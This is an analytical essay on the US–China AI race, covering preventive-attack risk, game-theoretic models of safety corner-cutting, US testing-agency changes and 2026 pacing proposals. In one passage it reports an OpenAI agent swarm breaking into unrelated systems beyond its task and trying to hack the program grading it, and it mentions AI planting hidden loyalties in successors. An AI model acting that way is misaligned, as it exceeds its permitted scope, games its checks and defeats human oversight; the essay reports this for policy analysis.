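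The most serious objection is the risk of escalation. According to Mazarr, neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, so the threat of a full attack is not credible. He also thinks the comparison with the Cold War is mistaken, because the superpowers were fairly safe from each other when neither could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both being able and willing to strike first. He expects each side to study the other's laboratories with near-paranoid suspicion, and a misunderstanding could then start a war.

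Delaney puts numbers on the argument, starting with a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he sees a 60% chance that it would take action that set American AI back by at least six months. If it did, he sees a 60% chance that the United States would give way. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that MAIM works as a restraint. But the same figures also give a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down. This need not mean war, since the Americans might carry on in underground data centres, but it is still a very large risk to accept for a 25% chance of success.

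Mazarr would have both governments promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would spread out and protect the data centres so that an attack achieved little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want the United States to concentrate on surviving the transition to AGI, whatever course it takes, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. Hendrycks and his co-authors would emphasise a drawback of these measures, which is that a reckless government could not be stopped from building superintelligence if its data centres could not be disabled by force.

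### Misjudgement, nuclear weapons and Taiwan

A war could also begin without anybody deciding to attack an AI project. In their October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues point out that governments can count planes and missiles but have no reliable way to measure how much AI adds to an army. Two governments might look at the same facts and both expect to win. One might also enter a crisis without knowing that its enemy had broken into its networks. A country that wrongly expects to win has less reason to offer the concessions it could make if it knew it would lose.

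A race would also push armed forces to automate faster, which leaves less time for decisions in a crisis. Several governments have promised to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, but the Soviet Union built a partly automatic launch system known as the "dead hand". Rendall and colleagues think such a system might appeal to a weaker country falling further behind, because its leaders might hope that automatic retaliation would make up for a force that an enemy could destroy before they could respond. Using today's AI systems to advise on nuclear war is worrying because their abilities are uneven and an adversary can manipulate them, though AI might make better decisions than frightened people do.

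James Fearon argues that even superintelligence could not disarm a nuclear power. This is only limited reassurance, because even if he is right, Chinese leaders who don't know or believe it might still put their missiles on higher alert or prepare to launch them at the first warning. A false alarm would then be more dangerous.

Taiwan is where an AI race is most likely to make an existing quarrel worse. The island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Beijing claims it as Chinese territory. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would add to these tensions and make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into a war. If American leaders thought chips decided who ruled the world, they would find it harder to compromise over Taiwan. Export controls may also weaken one of China's reasons for restraint, because if China can't buy Taiwan's best chips, it has less to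 lose from a war that destroys the factories. But Beijing's claim is much older than the AI industry, and a failed invasion would be disastrous for China whatever happened to the chips.

The two kinds of conflict could also combine. Delaney says that missile strikes on American data centres would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

### Would anyone actually attack?

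Two RAND researchers, Burdette and Demelash (2025), were less alarmed. Their paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, works through three scenarios in which the prospect of AGI might lead to a preventive war, and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, lists four things that affect this probability: the kind of shift in power that leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what they would lose by attacking, and whether they think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway (quoted in Clark (2025), *Import AI 430*, the newsletter of Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark).

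A rough formula shows how these fit together. An attack looks worthwhile to a government if

p × s × L > C

Here p is the chance that the rival would otherwise gain a decisive advantage and use it against the government, s is the chance that an attack would prevent this, L is how bad the defeat would be, and C is the expected harm from attacking. Suppose defeat counts as a loss of 100 and an attack carries a one-in-five chance of a nuclear war that would be equally bad, so C is 20. Suppose also that the attack has a 50% chance of working. A government that puts p at 90% expects an attack to avoid a loss of 45, so it attacks, while one that puts p at 20% expects to avoid a loss of only 10 and doesn't. If the rival spreads out its data centres until an attack has only a 20% chance of working, even the government that puts p at 90% holds back, because the loss it expects to avoid falls to 18,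 which is less than the expected harm of 20.

The real values probably favour restraint. Rendall and colleagues expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would keep p low. Cyberattacks might also not do enough damage, and it is hard to imagine a government bombing a nuclear power's territory over what looks like harmless computing. But Rendall and colleagues add that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that leaders might take a similar risk if a rival's AI was visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

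Burdette and Demelash, the RAND researchers, also think that a country is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. A country that already has AGI knows what the technology can do, and may have better weapons for attacking and for defending itself. Katzke and Futerman, by contrast, mostly fear an attack by the country that is behind. The RAND researchers' view here is more awkward for the race argument than their other finding, because if China refused Aschenbrenner's bargain and kept working on its own superintelligence, the American-led coalition would have to choose between letting its advantage disappear and using force.

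The United States faced the same choice during its nuclear monopoly after 1945 and did not attack the Soviet Union. That supports the low estimate, although the American arsenal was small at first and nobody could be sure of a quick American victory.

### The case for going faster

In her chapter "Racing Toward Clarity", Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when governments have to guess what their rivals can do. Contrary to the usual worry about speed, she thinks a quick and reasonably open transition would reduce the danger by shortening this period. She assumes that governments could at least follow one another's progress through published tests and the size of training runs.

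Kreps also thinks AGI could help prevent crises. If a government were considering a blockade, for example, an AGI system could estimate how the other side would interpret it and how the conflict might spread. Rival governments would keep their own systems but might agree on common formats and assumptions. Their forecasts would be more alike, and the governments would be less likely to misread each other. She accepts that shared systems could also spread shared mistakes, and that a government hoping for a temporary advantage may prefer secrecy.

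Secrecy is a bigger problem for Kreps's argument than she suggests. A race for a decisive advantage gives both countries strong reasons to hide their progress, so the speed she wants would probably come without openness. Even with openness, if Chinese leaders could see that the United States was six months from being able to disarm them, they would have a stronger reason to attack than if they were unsure. Her argument works best if AGI does not give the winner a decisive advantage, because openness would then reassure both sides.

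Her timeline is also much longer than Aschenbrenner's. In 2025, she expected full AGI in 15 to 30 years, which would make the murky period very long. If AGI arrives much sooner, the period will be short even if no one does more to speed things up, and governments will have less time to build the common systems she has in mind.

### Is the danger in the technology or in the talk?

Physical facts determine how fast AI can improve, whether data centres can survive an attack, and whether anyone can find a submarine. But nobody has built superintelligence yet, so when leaders estimate p in the formula above, they have to rely on forecasts and on what their rivals say they intend to do.

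A RAND exercise, in which participants recommended how the American government should respond to the development of AGI, gives some direct evidence of how much this matters. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, one that would bypass the government's normal procedures. An exercise can't show what a president would do with real lives at stake. But the later RAND paper on preventive attack similarly concludes that the risk of such an attack is highest when leaders expect explosive growth and a decisive, lasting advantage for whoever is first.

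Clark thinks people who advise governments may make an attack more likely if they persuade leaders that AI will be immensely powerful, but will leave those leaders unprepared if they keep quiet. Aschenbrenner admitted in a podcast interview that his essay involved a similar trade-off, and said he hoped more Americans than Chinese would read it.

That hope overlooks the most likely way for the idea to reach Beijing, which is through American officials who adopt the essay's assumptions and act on them in public. Xi Jinping doesn't have to read the essay himself. Governments often take their cues from one another. China did not start a programme to breed cleverer citizens through gene editing, though some Westerners had predicted it would. When He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, scientists around the world were horrified, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three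 years. If Western governments had been calling gene editing the key to national power, Beijing might have seen it differently. On AI, by contrast, the American president has proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, warn that such talk could push China into a race it has not yet joined.

Chinese leaders could also reach the same view on their own. Chinese companies are working on AI that improves itself, and the party's theoretical journal has published a discussion of an intelligence explosion. If Americans stayed silent, they would probably delay Beijing's alarm more than prevent it.

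For now, most of the extra risk of war seems to come from how people describe the technology and what they say they will do with it. Mazarr finds that neither government yet behaves as if it were about to suffer a decisive defeat. This would change if one country's AI began improving so fast that its rivals could see themselves falling behind each month. They would then be reacting mainly to the technology, and softer language would reassure them much less. Even so, the Chinese government would have less reason to risk a nuclear war to prevent an American victory if it expected to survive one than if it had heard Americans hope for its collapse.

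## What does racing do to work on safety?

A race to superintelligence could end badly even if no country ever attacked another. One of the easiest ways to build AI faster is to spend less time and money on making it safe. A developer has more reason to do this if it fears coming second, and the race argument gives people reasons to fear that.

### A model of cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published the year before Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence, models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

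A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team builds a working AI, where e is the team's "enmity" towards the others. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

A team gains more by neglecting safety when μ is small, because the teams are then nearly equal in capability and the one that takes the most risk will probably win. When μ is large, the teams usually differ so much in capability that a small cut in safety rarely changes who wins.

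Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, and all the teams have chosen the same safety level s. One of them considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s × (1 − e), so the difference is s × e, and the expected gain is ε × s × e/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more likely to fail by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

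Teams go on cutting until the gain equals the loss, which happens when s = μ/(ne). Safety can't be higher than 1, so the equilibrium, which matches the one that Armstrong and colleagues derive, is

s = min(1, μ/(ne))

With two teams and μ = 1, full enmity (e = 1) gives a safety level of 0.5 and a 50% chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the safety level is 1 and there is no disaster.

In the model, two bitter rivals can't stay careful. If both take every precaution, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. A team that lowers its safety to 0.9 wins 59.5% of the time and raises its expected payoff to about 0.54, so its rival has to cut safety too. Once both have reached 0.5, each expects 0.25, half of what it expected at the start, but neither can do better by changing its safety level alone. If the rivals were less hostile, with e at 0.5, the same first cut would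 lower a team's expected payoff from 0.75 to about 0.74, so neither would make it.

### Fear of losing

Aschenbrenner's account of a permanent Chinese dictatorship is an argument for a high e. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be bad but survivable might put e at 0.5, while someone who thinks it would be as bad as losing control of AI would put it at 1. If both teams move from the first view to the second, the chance of disaster in this example rises from zero to one half, even though the technology is the same.

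The fear may be justified. If losing would be that bad, a team is right to accept some danger to avoid it. But both teams would still do better if they could agree to be careful.

Fewer teams also make the race safer in this version of the model, which seems to support Aschenbrenner's idea of merging the American laboratories. However, a merger that turns commercial rivals into national ones might also raise enmity, e. Five companies with an enmity of 0.4 would choose the same safety level as two national projects with an enmity of 1, namely 0.5 (again with μ = 1), so in that case the merger would not improve safety.

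Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowledge makes things worse. These are the chances of disaster for two teams with μ = 1, calculated from their formulas:

| What each team knows | e = 1 | e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak has to take risks with safety to have any chance of winning. If everyone's capability is public, a leader with a rival close behind also has to skimp on safety to stay in front, although one that is far enough ahead can take full precautions. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real teams were close to the first row, because nobody knew how hard it would be to build AI. Developers now publish test scores for each new model, so the last row is probably more realistic. In that row, halving enmity still reduces the danger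 a lot but doesn't remove it. Sarah Kreps hopes that open tests would calm rival governments, but the same openness could make developers less careful.

### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues list some refinements they did not attempt, such as different levels of enmity between different pairs of teams, uncertainty about how safe an AI is, and a race that unfolds over time. They also exclude values of e above 1, which would describe people who prefer a disaster to a rival's success. Several other omissions matter for real policy:

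- Some safety work makes AI more useful, so it need not slow a developer down.
- Teams cannot sign agreements, inspect one another or sabotage a rival.
- No government can impose the same rules on every team.
- Everyone agrees about how dangerous it is to cut corners.
- Safety is a choice made once, with no research that builds up over the years.

The model is therefore better evidence that fear of losing can raise the risk than of how large the increase would be. The 50% comes from the numbers in the example and is not a forecast.

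### When would two countries hold back?

Armstrong and his colleagues assume that competitors want to win. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), looks more closely at what a country gains by speeding up. In its model, two countries each choose either a normal pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first to reach AGI receives A and the second receives B. If either accelerates, both lose an amount c, which covers harm from misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers. If only one country accelerates, the other reaches AGI first with probability x, which is less than one half.

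Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. It pays if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

Suppose A is 100, x is 0.25 and c is 15. If second place is worth 60, a country that accelerates gains 10 and loses 15, so two countries that have agreed to hold back have no reason to cheat. If second place is worth only 20, a country that accelerates gains 20 and still loses 15, so each will accelerate whatever the other does. Lowering the value of second place has created a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries end up with 45 when they could have had 60 by holding back.

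Even when c is high enough for restraint to last, Abraham and colleagues find that each country will accelerate if it expects the other to. This follows from their assumption that the first country to accelerate causes all the extra danger. If the second country added the same amount of danger, it would gain 20 and lose 15 by accelerating, so it would still do so. But if it lost 25, it would do better to hold back even while its rival raced. Someone who thinks each additional reckless project makes a catastrophe much more likely therefore has a reason for restraint that doesn't depend on trusting China.

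Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts many rounds, in which AGI might arrive in any of them. Countries can then punish cheating, for example by agreeing that if either accelerates, both will do so from then on. If AGI is a long way off, this threat is enough to sustain cooperation as long as the two countries do better in each round by holding back together than by accelerating together. The threat is weaker when AGI seems close, because there may be no later round to carry it out in. If countries believe Aschenbrenner's prediction that superintelligence is only a few years away, cooperation is therefore harder in this model, even if he is wrong.

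Punishment also requires each country to notice when the other has accelerated, so the report stresses ways to verify an agreement. The report assumes that both governments see the same benefits and dangers, but acknowledges that this may be false. A government that cares more about spreading AI through its factories than about reaching AGI might see a trap in a treaty that Washington considers stable.

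### Lost time

*Against Racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that if racing doubles the speed of development, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of models and use it in their work before developers replace it. For example, suppose that a new generation normally arrives every 12 months and that fixing a dangerous flaw takes nine months. Researchers would normally finish three months before the next generation arrives, but at double speed they would finish three months after it.

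People who favour racing reply that safety research needs the newest models, because results from weak systems may not apply to strong ones and because capable AI could do much of the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that frontier models may help, but think a developer in a race will put most of its workers, human and AI, on improving the models or fending off rivals. That seems likely, though with enough AI workers, even a small share of them might do more safety work than people could have done in a much longer time.

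Racing also makes existing safety research less useful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain this using two terms from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A developer's "safety range" is the level of capability it can handle safely, and its "capability frontier" is the level it has reached. Tests for deception, dangerous abilities or hidden goals can warn a developer that its frontier is about to exceed its safety range. But the warning is of little use if the developer feels it can't stop because of the race.

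Solving the alignment problem would not rule out a coup or a war. *Against Racing to AGI* argues that governments need laws, public debate and international agreements to deal with these risks, and that these can't be sped up as much as software development can. A race also encourages secrecy, since publishing a discovery helps competitors. The public then knows less about what it is debating, and rival countries find it harder to develop safety methods together or check that they are keeping their promises to each other.

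The weakest part of the paper is the scoring meant to show why racing isn't worthwhile. At first a country gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then reduce the score for both racing from 2 to 1 because of the dangers to safety, but racing is still better whatever the rival does. It stops being clearly better only when they also reduce the score for racing alone from 4 to 3, on the grounds that the winner might not dominate anyone. Under their scoring, the danger to safety isn't enough to stop a race. They could have given it more weight by recognising, as the RAND report does, that a country racing alone is dangerous too.

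### What if some developers don't want to slow down?

A philosophy teacher writes in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* that many students, once they understand the argument that AI could cause human extinction, ask why people are still building it. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a July 2025 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky, whose 2021 series had warned against the competition frame, rejected the common answer that everyone would like to slow down but nobody can risk going first.

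By then he was working at Anthropic. He thought that too many of the people building AI either did not believe in the danger or did not mind it. He suspected that some would happily accept a 10% chance of destroying the world for a 10% chance of owning the most successful business in history. If Anthropic withdrew, he expected its competitors to be delighted and to find it easier to recruit. Even if everyone who shared his worries left the industry, he thought AI development would slow only slightly, mostly because fewer skilled people would be working on it. He therefore did not see Anthropic's participation as a betrayal in a prisoner's dilemma, and compared it to fighting off tigers in the wilderness.

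A small change to the model in *Racing to the Precipice* shows how much this could matter. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 0.5, both teams choose complete safety. If both believed that cutting safety was only half as dangerous as it really is, each would expect to gain twice as much as it lost from a small cut. Each would expect further cuts to help too, and would keep cutting until it had no precautions left. The teams would dislike each other no more than before, so making them friendlier would only partly solve the problem, and somebody would also have to convince them of the danger.

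Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, suggested that the leaders of other companies might be more worried than they admitted in public. Karnofsky replied that he knew many of the people involved and would be very surprised if that were true of Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or the people developing AI in China. He accepted that worried people would have had a larger effect if they had withdrawn ten years earlier, but he doubted that anyone would have made much use of the extra time.

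Karnofsky had a large personal stake in the question. He is married to Anthropic's president, and his argument implies that it can be right to work for a company that tries to stay at the front of the race. The argument is still reasonable about what one company can achieve by leaving, but it is much weaker against rules that apply to everyone, and he didn't use it that way. He said that if everybody thought as he did, they would probably pause development, and that the risk could not become really low unless governments held all developers to the same rules. He also treats his competitors' beliefs as mostly fixed, though some of them might take the danger more seriously if politicians told them less often that the greatest danger was losing to China.

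He defended working at Anthropic partly by arguing that a company at the frontier can invent safety precautions that hardly slow it down, and that competitors may then copy them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, has spread through the industry in this way. Critics answer that companies adopted it because it makes AI more useful, and that it may not make superintelligence any safer. But if precautions that hardly slow a company down can provide much of the safety needed, safety and speed conflict less than they do in the models above.

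### Companies or countries?

Much of the pressure to hurry comes from commercial competition unrelated to China. Karnofsky described the industry as many parties racing to make as much money as they could. Abraham and colleagues mention that in 2025 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin urged the company's AI team to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI. Google's closest competitors at the time were American. Even without Chinese laboratories, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would still have competed for customers and researchers.

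The two kinds of pressure need different remedies. Congress could relieve much of the commercial pressure by itself, because a law requiring every American developer to spend three months testing a new model would not make any of them lose ground to another. But the same law would set all of them back three months against Chinese developers, and this is where the race argument has the most influence. Opponents of state AI laws made this argument in 2025. Even if engineers cut corners mainly for commercial reasons, fear of China can stop the government from doing anything about it.

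Governments under national pressure also classify research or treat cooperation with foreign scientists as a threat, which companies would not do for profit. Karnofsky wanted the United States and other democracies to keep a lead in AI, partly because he thought it might help them negotiate limits, but he said he would not be excited about using the lead to crush everyone else. He wondered whether governments should instead announce that they hoped to get through the transition to advanced AI without large changes in the balance of power. If China believed them, it would have less to fear from coming second, and its developers would have less reason to cut corners on safety.

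### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

Changes to the government office that tests AI models give some evidence of how priorities have shifted. When the AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave it a new mandate. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists six duties, three of which concern foreign competitors or governments. CAISI was to compare American AI with that of adversaries and study the state of international competition; to look for backdoors (hidden ways to control a system) in adversaries' models; and to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and help secure American dominance of international standards.

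The last of these duties is the clearest change. In 2024 the Biden administration wanted to build an international framework for governing AI, but its successor told the same office to protect American companies from other countries' rules. Carvao (2025) saw the renaming as a shift from reducing long-term risks to pursuing speed and global competitiveness.

The office kept working on safety, though. It kept its voluntary agreements with developers and was told to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. These examples aren't exhaustive, but they don't include loss of control, and an office that concentrates on demonstrable risks will tend to neglect a danger that nobody can demonstrate until it is too late.

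It is hard to say how much of this was due to the race. Lutnick's complaint about censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" was a domestic one. The new foreign duties fit the race argument better. CAISI soon carried them out by testing the Chinese model DeepSeek, which it judged inferior in accuracy, security and cost efficiency, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). Such a test can reveal real security flaws, but it also promotes American products.

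Interest in testing then revived. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it examine their models before release. Its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were still in force in an updated form, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In June Trump signed an executive order on AI and security, which was mainly about cyber defence and provided for a clearinghouse to find and fix software flaws (ANSI, *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, 2026). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in August the White House completed a voluntary scheme for testing how well new models can hack, weeks after rogue AI agents had broken into companies. The break-ins are a more obvious reason for that scheme than anything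 China did.

More of the work also moved out of public view. By September the White House had still not published its testing scheme, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent among its members (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). By then the testing office had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The administration planned to move three of the office's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

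In November PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. The centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A government has good reasons to keep some results secret, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers would help criminals. But if the centre publishes nothing, outside researchers can't check its methods or learn from them, and foreign governments have less reason to trust its conclusions. This secrecy is close to what Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum predicted, though a White House that wanted more control over a small agency might have done the same without a race.

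### What national-security attention has brought

Testers gained access that they might not otherwise have had, most of which outside academics would find hard to arrange. NIST, the standards agency that housed CAISI, reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on advanced models that the companies had not released. Developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so testers could see what a model was capable of if someone got around its protections. The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings and let experts from across the government take part.

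Officials who care about national security have obvious reasons to study cyberattacks and biological weapons, and some of their tests could also reveal abilities that a rogue AI would need, so the race argument didn't simply take attention away from safety. In official policy, it seems to have taken attention away from the parts of safety that don't look like defence against an enemy, such as alignment and international limits. Karnofsky's list of useful work in 2021 began with alignment research and better strategic thinking. Aschenbrenner also wanted alignment research, but his most urgent requests were for secure laboratories, data centres and power plants. In 2026 Anthropic's advice to Washington was mostly about chips and copying.

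Those requests to governments don't show that researchers inside the companies abandoned alignment. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that there was far more practical safety work to do than there used to be. He listed 39 projects, including training deceptive models in order to study them and training AI systems to do alignment research.

The two agendas overlap most on lab security. A thief who copies a model can remove its safeguards, and a developer that knows a rival may have stolen its work has less reason to slow down. But the companies fell far short of the security Aschenbrenner wanted. *Against Racing to AGI* cites a five-level scale on which only the highest level would stop a determined attack by a powerful state. In 2025 people generally placed the AI companies at level two or three, and a few months of quick fixes would not take them to four or five. National-security attention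 has given the companies more reason to improve, but this is weaker evidence that it has helped security than the 40 evaluations are that it has helped testing.

Karnofsky distinguishes between protecting a model's confidentiality, which means preventing theft, and protecting its integrity, which means preventing tampering. The distinction affects how useful security work is. If ten companies have similar models, an attacker needs to steal only one. Even if each company has an independent 90% chance of keeping its model safe, there is only a 35% chance that none is stolen. But each company that prevents tampering helps, even if others fail. If attackers corrupt seven of the ten models, people can still rely on the other three.

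He had begun to think that companies should emphasize integrity more, which also matters for alignment. Once AI systems do much of the research, one of them could plant a hidden loyalty in its successor, and some of the controls that keep out foreign spies would also make that harder. Someone who thinks only about a race with China will tend to put confidentiality first, because a stolen model wipes out the lead. A company could then spend heavily on keeping Chinese spies away from its models and still have little protection against the models themselves.

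## Can the leading country slow down without losing its lead?

Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to have a two-year lead partly so that it could use some of that time for safety. Karnofsky had raised this idea in 2021.

If the rival's speed doesn't change, a country with a 12-month lead can spend nine months on testing and repairs and still finish three months ahead. But it may have given up time to get that lead. Suppose that at a normal pace it would reach dangerous AI in five years, six months ahead of its rival, and that by racing it would get there in three years, 12 months ahead. If it spends its whole lead on safety, it has five and a half years in total at the normal pace but only four if it races. Racing then makes sense only if the extra six months at the end, when researchers can study nearly dangerous systems, are worth more than the two years it gave up earlier.

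The plan also depends on four conditions:

- The leader knows roughly how far ahead it is.
- Its rival can't easily copy its work.
- It recognises the danger before the lead has run out.
- It then chooses to slow down, although it might win by carrying on.

In the autumn of 2026 the heads of several American AI companies said they wanted to slow down, so these conditions can be compared with actual events.

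### Why Amodei wanted to slow down

Amodei used to think slowing AI made little sense. When people called for a pause in 2023, he saw no good use for the extra time, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying them to learn how to make dangerous AI safe would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), he gave two reasons for changing his mind.

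One was that AI had begun to speed up AI research. He thought this was the main reason progress had become drastically faster since about that summer, and he feared that AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it.

The other was an attack by OpenAI's own agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. A swarm of agents broke into systems that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task. Some sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed, and the swarm tried to hack the program that graded its work. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that in six to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over computers across the whole internet. He added that similar but milder incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

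His remedy was pacing, which means developing frontier AI more slowly than the maximum possible speed without halting it. He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the kind of access its employees have. They check whether it keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
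2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two, if spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the danger. He also claimed that a coordinated slowdown could happen without companies losing their commercial advantage or the United States losing its lead.

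These events are fairly good evidence that a leader can recognise danger in time, at least when the danger is visible. The agents' activity was conspicuous. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) lists other places they reached that summer, including a German software wiki, which they used as a message board, and a non-public portal for Australian Medicare statistics. OpenAI eventually notified more than 100 organisations. A system that hid its intentions until it was strong enough to act on them would give no such warning, and outside evaluators would have to find the problem by examining how the company had trained it.

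### Whose lead is it?

Sam Altman and Elon Musk also called for pacing, according to Parrack. But a company that slows down alone gives up its own lead, which may be only a few weeks over an American competitor. The United States being months ahead of China does little for Anthropic if OpenAI overtakes it. This is why Amodei's second step matters so much, and why he asked for government support. Some agreements between competing companies are legally difficult, even when their purpose is safety.

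David Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, did not trust the companies to do it. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Amodei had compared the embedded evaluators to officials who work inside banks. Karpf replied that banks listen to those officials because the government can punish a bank that doesn't. METR can report that a company has broken a promise, but it can't fine the company or stop a training run.

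Bauschard saw a contradiction in Amodei's wish to slow down and also keep a commanding lead. He asked why, if AI becomes powerful enough to matter more than factories, energy and alliances, anyone should assume that the United States will still control it. Amodei could answer that slowing down is meant to make control more likely, but this works only if the United States is willing to give up some of its lead when control is in doubt. Its president was not keen to do so.

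President Trump had proclaimed that whoever wins AI wins. When he met Xi Jinping in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (November 2026). He evidently believed that slowing down out of caution would give China time to catch up.

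### The Super Intelligence Dialogue

China's commerce ministry announced on September 24 that the Chinese and US governments had held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington that week, he and Trump agreed that their governments would continue with a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November. They also agreed to set up a channel for the governments to warn each other about serious incidents.

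The agreement left many details unsettled. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents were serious enough for the channel or what each government would have to tell the other. The White House also said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, but the Chinese announcement, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), still called it artificial intelligence.

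On November 10 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi would advance the dialogue when they met in Shenzhen the following week. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later the talks were still due, and officials had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

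The clearest result of Trump and Xi's meeting on November 19 concerned the military use of AI. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the Chinese account, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Neither account mentions a session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether the round promised for November took place. The two presidents were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

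The military agreement may make an accidental war less likely, but it does not limit how fast either country develops AI. On the day of the meeting, Trump told the other Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). The next day, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead, which he called the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

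The incident channel could be more useful for pacing, since a warning from China about an escaped system would help American developers recognise the same fault in their own. But each government has a reason to keep quiet, because an honest report of what an AI system did also shows its rival how capable that system is.

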